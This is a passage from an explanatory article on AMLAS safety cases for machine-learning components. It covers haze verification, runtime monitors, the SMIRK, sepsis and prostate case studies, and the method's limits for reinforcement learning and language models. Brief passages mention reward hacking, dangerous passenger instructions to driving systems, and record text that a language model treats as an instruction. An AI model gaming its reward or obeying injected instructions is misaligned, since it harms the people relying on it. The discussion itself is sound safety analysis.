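This search is fast but can miss failures. If the network recognises a sign at a haze level of 0.5, the search never tries 0.3, where the network might fail. For formal verification, the tool treats ε as an unknown between 0 and a chosen limit. It looks for any value at which a wrong answer scores at least as high as the right one. If no such value exists, the network classifies that image correctly at every level of haze up to the limit.

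The researchers tried DeepCert on German speed limit signs. The network that was most accurate on clear images, at 98.8%, was no longer the best once haze exceeded about 0.7. For formal verification, they used only 30 images of one type of sign and the two least accurate of their six networks, which scored about 82% and 85% on clear images. The proofs gave the same limits as the tests for all 30 images. This is encouraging for the faster, test-based search, but the sample is too small to show that it rarely misses a failure.

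In the AMLAS example, the stop-sign detector's mean average precision falls below 0.90 when ε exceeds 0.5, so the detector no longer meets MLR1. Paterson and colleagues present the plot of this result as an illustration, not a measurement of a real detector. They write that if the car will only encounter ε values below 0.5 in normal operation, the team may argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement.

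That argument requires a way to convert ε into something that people can observe, such as visibility. The following estimate is not from their paper. In a standard model of fog, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera falls exponentially with distance. If visibility V is the distance at which 5% remains, then for an object at distance *d*

ε ≈ 1 − e^(−3d/V)

For a sign 80 metres away, ε reaches 0.5 when visibility is about 350 metres. If visibility drops to 100 metres, ε stays above 0.5 until the car is within about 23 metres of the sign. A single figure of 0.5 for the whole image therefore cannot show whether the car will detect the sign in time. DeepCert also applies the same haze to every pixel, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

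### What a local robustness proof leaves open

A *local robustness* proof shows that a network's answer stays the same for every small change to one input. If the network has mistaken a stop sign for an advertisement, the proof may show only that it makes the same mistake on slightly altered versions of the image. DeepCert avoids this by checking for the correct label. Even so, a proof about one photograph does not cover the same sign from a different angle, and a proof about haze does not cover haze combined with ivy.

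Most such proofs limit how much each pixel may change, which is a poor guide to how a network will perform in bad weather. In the DeepCert experiments, two networks tolerated the same change, 0.002, to the pixels of one image. One recognised the sign up to a haze level of 0.451, but the other failed at 0.225. On another image, the network that tolerated larger pixel changes tolerated less haze.

AMLAS therefore requires a justification that the formal property represents the intent of the safety requirement, and a claim that the mathematical model represents the network and its environment. For the fog proof, the second claim depends on how closely the haze formula approximates real fog. A stop-sign detector must also place its bounding box correctly, and Paterson and colleagues refer to a different method for verifying that.

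### Installing the model in the car

Stage 6 begins with a log of the developers' assumptions about the deployed system. These cover the processor, the camera, the software libraries and the kind of images the model will receive. The team then checks the actual platform against the log.

In the stop-sign example, the processor is the one the developers assumed, but the software library is different. They trained the detector with TensorFlow, and the car needs TensorFlow Lite, a version for small devices. Converting the model means storing its weights at lower precision. For example, a weight between −1 and 1 stored in eight bits can take only 256 values, about 0.008 apart. As with the runway detector, this rounding could cause new misses.

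The team therefore repeats the verification on the car's hardware to show that the converted detector still meets SR1, SR2 and SR3. EASA has a similar objective for changes made after training. The team also has to repeat any formal proof, because a proof about the original weights does not cover the rounded ones.

Next, the team tests the detector as part of the car. An integration test plan lists the tests, the expected results and why these tests are enough. Hawkins and colleagues mention simulation, tests with real hardware connected to a simulator, and *shadow deployment*, where the new system runs alongside an established one without controlling anything. Each method can reveal faults that tests of the model alone miss, such as a delay between the camera and the brakes. Simulators often leave out sensor noise, such as laser reflections, so Hawkins and colleagues prefer tests with the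 real system where possible.

Version 1 also had an *erroneous behaviour log*, in which the team predicted the model's mistakes and showed that the rest of the system could tolerate them. For example, a pedestrian who disappears for a few frames has probably not vanished, so the car can ignore the gap. The 2025 pattern replaces this log with the assumptions log. The pattern's remaining claim about operation is that the team will manage violated assumptions acceptably. However, under SR1 the detector may miss signs in 5% of frames even when every assumption holds, and the new pattern has no separate claim that the car can cope with those misses. Paterson and colleagues still call for recovery mechanisms in the text, and a careful team would keep the older claim.

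### Monitoring for unfamiliar inputs

Once the car is on the road, *online monitoring* checks whether the component still meets its safety requirements. This is hard because the car has no labels to compare with the detector's outputs. If the detector misses a sign, the miss usually goes undetected unless a map shows that a sign should be there. Monitors therefore look for indirect evidence of problems, such as inputs that differ from the training data. Detecting such inputs is called *out-of-distribution* (OOD) detection.

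An input can be unfamiliar to a model for several reasons, which Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) illustrate with traffic signs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may have contained too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of how the developers set up the training. Checking the car's location could catch the first problem but not the other two.

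Hodge and colleagues want measurable requirements for monitors, with a target for how many unfamiliar inputs a monitor detects and a limit on its false alarms. They also cite a comparison in which 20 detection methods did clearly worse when the training labels were unreliable. Poor labels can therefore weaken both the detector and the monitor meant to catch its mistakes.

Dario and colleagues measured how much monitors help a runway detector. They trained a small version of YOLO on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They then added three monitors:

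- An ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the permitted range.
- An OOD monitor compared the brightness, saturation, complexity and number of edges in each image with the training images.
- A model monitor compared values inside the network with those it had produced for correct detections.

The results, as shares of all test images, were:

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors let through | Correct results rejected |
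|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD only | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD only | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model only | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the share of images with undetected errors, from 20.2% to 10.5%. But they also rejected 31.1% of all images even though the detector had been right about them. Dario and colleagues conclude that this makes availability too low for safety-critical use.

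Most of the reduction in errors came simply from rejecting many images. The three monitors together rejected 40.8% of the images and removed 9.7 percentage points of errors, while rejecting the same share at random would have removed 8.2. Most of the improvement over chance came from the model monitor, which caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have. Error reduction doesn't fully measure the ODD monitor's performance, because that monitor is meant to reject images from outside the permitted range even if the detector is right about them.

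A second experiment added fog, blur and other effects to the images. In the densest simulated fog, the detector made errors on 29.3% of images, and the OOD monitor let through errors on only 1.2%. But the monitor also rejected correct results on 66.6% of images, so it was mainly recognising fog rather than the detector's mistakes. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the detector made errors on 38.6% of images, and the monitor let through errors on 32.7%. The blur evidently did not change simple measures such as brightness enough to trigger the monitor.

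These figures come from one small detector and deliberately simple monitors, which processed each image separately. More sophisticated monitors, or ones that combine successive frames, might do much better. For a stop-sign detector, the team would need its own measurements before using a monitor to support the claim that it can manage violated assumptions.

The car also needs a safe response when a monitor raises an alarm. Version 1 gives the example of returning control to the driver when the light drops below the permitted level. This may work at dusk, when the light fades gradually, but a fog bank can appear within seconds, and a driver who has been relying on the automation may not be ready to take over. Slowing down might be safer, provided that the car does not do it too often.

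### Keeping the safety case valid

*Offline monitoring* checks for changes that could make the requirements themselves unsuitable. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had used AMLAS. Deployment revealed that the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, so the developers had to reconsider the original hazard analysis. If the stop-sign team learned that road workers were using hand-held signs, it would likewise have to revisit assumption A1.1.

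Part of the work must also be repeated when the model is updated. AMLAS applies the deployment stage to every new version. If the developers retrain the detector on images of signs that cars have missed, those images become development data, and the testers need new images to check whether the detector has learned to handle similar signs.

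## What published AMLAS safety cases found, and where the method stops

The stop-sign detector is an illustration with few measured results, so it cannot show how well AMLAS works on an actual design. Four published applications give a better idea: a pedestrian braking system called SMIRK, a satellite that reports wildfires, a program that recommends sepsis treatment, and a tool that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. SMIRK is the most useful to study because its developers did not create AMLAS, and they published the software, the data and the full safety case.

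### How SMIRK works

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe a two-year project by a Swedish research institute and several companies. They believe it was the first complete use of AMLAS by a team other than its developers, although the developers did give the team a workshop.

SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a YOLO detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether the object resembles the training images. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar objects well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. Simple rules then reject physically impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

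The developers chose a very small ODD: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed.

The SMIRK safety case identifies two hazards: the system could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something else (ghost braking). It rates the first as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. Hawkins and colleagues advise against this kind of reliance on the driver.

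The simulator supplied eight human figures and five geometric shapes, such as cones and cubes. Scripts moved each figure through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. Half of the human figures are men, three are women and one is a child, which roughly matches the victims of fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden. But that balance applies only to the data as a whole, because the developers put each figure in just one of the three data sets. The detector was trained on two men and one woman. The 208,884 verification images show another woman, the child and a male construction worker, plus two of the shapes.

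### SMIRK's test results

Engineers from a different company carried out the verification. These are the main results:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
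| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 metres | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The 93% comes from the AMLAS example that a detector could meet without ever reporting anyone. SMIRK's measure counts correct detections instead, so a silent detector would score zero. (A perfect detector would score only about 96%, because the remaining images contain no pedestrian.)

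Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. But they first state the fourth requirement as allowing two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while their results table uses 3%. With the 1% limit, neither version passes, because the detector alone makes too many false detections and the detector with the monitor misses pedestrians in too many sequences.

The published tables also show that the monitor removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car. The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of these misses. All three pedestrian figures went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the 92,592 images within 50 metres should show him. On that estimate, SMIRK missed him in about 8% of the images that show him, which is above the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures was 3.2%. SMIRK is also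 required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

Borg and colleagues looked closely at the child instead, because the detector made most of its errors on that figure. Most of these errors were beyond 80 metres, outside the range in the requirements. Within 80 metres, SMIRK correctly detected the child in 99.4% of images, an encouraging result for a detector trained only on adults.

The misses matter more because once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it from then on. A single wrong rejection can therefore prevent braking altogether. This did not happen in the four driving tests with the construction worker.

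### What the driving tests covered

The team could not test all 2,430 combinations of figure, position, speed and angle in complete drives. They chose 25 that included every pair of values at least once, a common way to limit the number of tests. Such a selection can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values are combined. They also repeated the tests with random changes of up to 10%.

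SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios but hit the pedestrian in two of them. Both still counted as passes, because the safety requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent, and some collisions are unavoidable by then. In one of the two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car was still travelling at 15.99 metres per second when it hit the pedestrian.

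That figure is odd, because with the braking achieved in the other collision, the car should have slowed by about 4 metres per second over that distance. A late radar alarm could explain it. The team measured SMIRK's delay from the alarm, so a late alarm would still give a delay of zero. The radar is also outside the ML component, so the AMLAS case does not cover it.

SMIRK never braked for a geometric shape, but this is weak evidence that it would avoid ghost braking on a real road. Borg and colleagues point out that nothing appears in the simulator unless a script puts it there, so the detector never had to distinguish a pedestrian from a dog, a dustbin or a poster of a person. They consider it an open question how to specify such negative examples for simulated data.

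### What the SMIRK team found difficult

The developers spent a lot of time agreeing on what counted as an error. In the model tests, a detection is false if the predicted box overlaps the true box too little. If the detector finds a distant child but draws the box slightly wrong, the test can count this as a false positive, even though braking would be right. To avoid this confusion, the developers now use "ghost braking" for mistakes by the whole system.

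The monitor also took several attempts. When the autoencoder received the whole image, the background hid the difference between a person and a cone. It worked better when it received only the contents of the detector's bounding box, stretched to a standard shape. It remained unreliable for objects closer than 10 metres, so the developers switched it off at that range.

Reviewers from the partner organisations checked the requirements by reading the documents separately and then comparing the problems they had found. The overlap gives an estimate of how many problems remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's problems, so may have found half of all the problems, which would make 30 in total. Together they found 25, so about five are probably left. This is one of the few ways to measure how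 complete a list is, but it assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. If both overlook the same kind of hazard, the estimate will be too low.

Some of the difficulties were legal. The companies did not want their names on anything that might suggest liability, so the team removed most of the details of who contributed what. The team also warns that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. These legal concerns help explain why so few companies publish safety cases for their products.

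The team had to produce all 34 documents and other items that AMLAS then required, even for one pedestrian on an empty road. They found the process workable alongside ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a car's functions are inadequate for the situation even though nothing has broken. They could also use results from prototypes they had built before adopting either method.

### Wildfires, sepsis and prostate cancer

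AMLAS's own authors helped to write the other three cases. The following comparison draws mainly on the summaries by Paterson and colleagues:

| System | Main hazards | Stage of use |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite wildfire alert | Missing a real fire; reporting a false one | Simulated mission |
| AI Clinician for sepsis | Unsafe doses of fluids or drugs | Proof of concept |
| Prostate cancer diagnosis | Includes correctly reporting cancer but marking too little tissue | Clinical trials and clinical use |

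The wildfire team applied all six stages and published a complete argument organised around the two hazards. Craft Prospect, a project partner, now uses AMLAS in its work on other autonomous space technologies, according to a statement on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page.

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, hospital mortality exceeds 40% among patients whose blood pressure fails, and doctors still debate the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

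That debate makes the first two stages of AMLAS difficult, because experts may disagree about the right dose for a patient in a way they would not about whether a stop sign is present. The team therefore asked which treatments would clearly be dangerous. Clinicians, ML developers and safety engineers defined unsafe scenarios, worked out how the model's recommendations could contribute to them, and turned these findings into constraints on the model, including on how it learns. The constraints are a partial specification, since a model could avoid every listed danger and still recommend poor treatment.

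Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, stress that safety considerations in healthcare make sense only within the wider clinical setting. Even a thorough safety case cannot replace evidence from patients. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, found that most evidence for using AI to adjust fluids came from past records, and that unsupervised use would need stronger evidence.

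The prostate tool is the only one of the four in clinical use. The hazard that emerged there is a reason to monitor tools after deployment, but it also shows that a team can follow AMLAS and still start from an incomplete list of hazards.

### Whether AMLAS makes systems safer

The four cases show that teams in different fields can follow AMLAS and produce the documents it requires, but not that the resulting systems cause less harm. Showing that would require comparing, for instance, similar products developed with and without AMLAS. Accidents may be too rare for such a study, so researchers could instead give the same flawed design to teams using different methods and count how many flaws each method exposes. Paterson and colleagues plan further case studies, but these will examine whether AMLAS is practical and produces a clear safety case.

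SMIRK offers some evidence that publishing a safety case is useful. Its developers reported results for each group of pedestrians, so an outsider can find the problem with the construction worker without running the software. But the independent testers had the same results and still concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, so having the data does not guarantee that reviewers will notice the problem.

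Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS has supported guidance from the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and England's National Health Service (NHS), which has issued a healthcare supplement to AMLAS. They also mention ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. These organisations evidently consider the method useful, which is another indirect sign of its value, but their guidance does not measure its effect on accidents.

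### Adapting AMLAS to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model's actions determine which situations it meets, so developers cannot check all the data beforehand. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces AMLAS's three data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The developers do not see the verification plan. The data criteria apply mainly to the simulator, which has to behave like the real world and cover the conditions of use.

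They tried this on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal before its energy runs out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The vehicle earns a reward for getting closer to the goal and loses points for entering an unsafe zone or hitting the obstacle. The results were:

| Measure | Limit | 1,000 internal tests | 500 random verification tests | 250 tests starting near the obstacle |
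|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Missions that hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random tests but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Testers found this weakness by choosing difficult situations, as AMLAS recommends. Imrie and colleagues advise the team to return to stage 3.

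The random tests are also weaker evidence than they appear. With 1,000 trials, a measured success rate of 60.2% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the table gives an average across missions. If half the missions spent no time in unsafe zones and the other half spent 30 steps there, the average would be 15 steps and half the missions would break the limit.

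The testers also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle and used a tool to calculate the probability of each outcome, which gave a success rate of 60.4%. This agrees with the random tests but adds little independent evidence, because the model's probabilities came from 5,000 runs in the same simulator. The paper's formulas also appear to swap two labels. As printed, they require the vehicle to *hit the obstacle* in at least 60% of missions and reach the goal in at most 10%. The reported results suggest that the mistake is only in the text, but it shows why AMLAS calls for a justification that a formal property matches the intent of the requirement.

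A further difficulty is reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. For example, the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage its load. A high reward is therefore poor evidence of safety. Imrie and colleagues want tests that look for such behaviour and an error log that records whole sequences of actions.

An earlier safety case covers a reinforcement-learning component in the Quanser QCar, a physical research vehicle. Its developers applied only three stages of AMLAS, and did so after the component existed.

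### Driving by instruction

Some newer driving systems accept written instructions as well as camera images, so a passenger might tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing approaches, including those based on AMLAS, do not cover the hazards these instructions create.

Yu and colleagues list nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing, and identify what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. They also record what should happen after a safe instruction, because a car that refused everything would be useless. They then develop two argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting suitable ones, and apply them to SimLingo, a research system that drives in a simulator.

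The criticism of existing safety cases is fair, but the new patterns leave the hardest part to the evidence. Nine situations are easy to list, while people can word an instruction in any number of ways, and "overtake now" may be safe or deadly depending on the traffic. The procedure also tells developers to search the system's documents for evidence supporting each of the lowest-level claims but has no step for finding evidence against them, so it seems likely to encourage confirmation bias.

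### Where large language models break the chain

Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS is primarily meant for conventional components, such as image classifiers, and not for large language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text. An invented example shows which steps of AMLAS still work for a language model. A hospital wants to use one from an outside supplier to draft patients' discharge letters.

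**A general-purpose model has no single function.** The hospital can start stage 1 normally. One hazard is a letter that omits a medicine, and a safety requirement could limit such omissions to one letter in 1,000. But the same model will also answer a nurse's question about a dose if the software lets her type one. The hospital would have to block other uses or analyse their hazards too. The supplier has a harder task because it does not know all the uses of its model. AMLAS's top claim depends on allocated safety requirements, which a general-purpose model does not have.

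Testing is harder too, because many different letters can be correct, so somebody has to judge each one, and the judge's mistakes affect the result. If the judge finds no omissions in 3,000 independent letters, the 3/n bound gives an omission rate of at most one in 1,000. That bound rises to about one in 500 if the judge notices only half of all omissions. Using a second language model as the judge would save time, but the hospital would also need evidence about that model.

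The hospital's model has **no bounded input domain**, whereas the stop-sign team could list its 1,728 combinations of conditions. The hospital can restrict the input to its own patient records, but a record may contain abbreviations, contradictions, a pasted email or even a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. Without a list of conditions, the hospital has little basis for applying the completeness criterion in stage 3. It can still test a representative sample of past records, which supports a claim about ordinary use but provides little evidence about rare or hostile inputs.

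If an outside supplier provides the model, the hospital probably cannot inspect the training data or the development log, which weakens the evidence for stages 3 and 4. The damage is limited because AMLAS uses that evidence mainly to increase confidence in the test results. Keeping the tests independent is a bigger problem, since the model may have seen published test questions in training. The hospital would do better to test with its own unpublished records, with the patients' privacy protected.

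The supplier may also replace the model. The new version could write better letters on average and still omit medicines more often, so the old test results would no longer support the safety case. The hospital would need a contract that keeps the same version in place or gives it time to repeat the tests before each change.

AMLAS is therefore still useful to an organisation that uses a language model for one narrow task and controls its inputs and outputs, but it is much less useful to the supplier of a general-purpose model.

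### Safety cases for whole systems and general-purpose models

York's wider methods address part of this problem. Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS with SACE, York's guidance for whole autonomous systems, or with industry-specific standards. They also point to the 2025 BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument for building the overall safety case. In the hospital, a case for the whole system could include a pharmacist who compares each letter with the prescription record, so the model would be only one of the safeguards against a missing medicine. The hospital would still have to show that the pharmacist catches enough omissions, especially after months of seeing correct letters.

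A supplier that cannot list the uses of its model can still list harms it wants to prevent. It might claim that people cannot use the model to write working attack software. This claim does not require the model to have a single function, but ordinary sampling of inputs cannot support it, because an attacker chooses the inputs most likely to succeed and can keep trying. Testers therefore have to look for the best attack they can find, and if they find none, that may only mean they were less skilled or less patient than a real attacker.

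This makes the search for defeaters more important than it is for a stop-sign detector. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes applying Assurance 2.0. A supplier that did so would have to reopen the safety case whenever somebody discovered a new kind of attack, even if the model had not changed.
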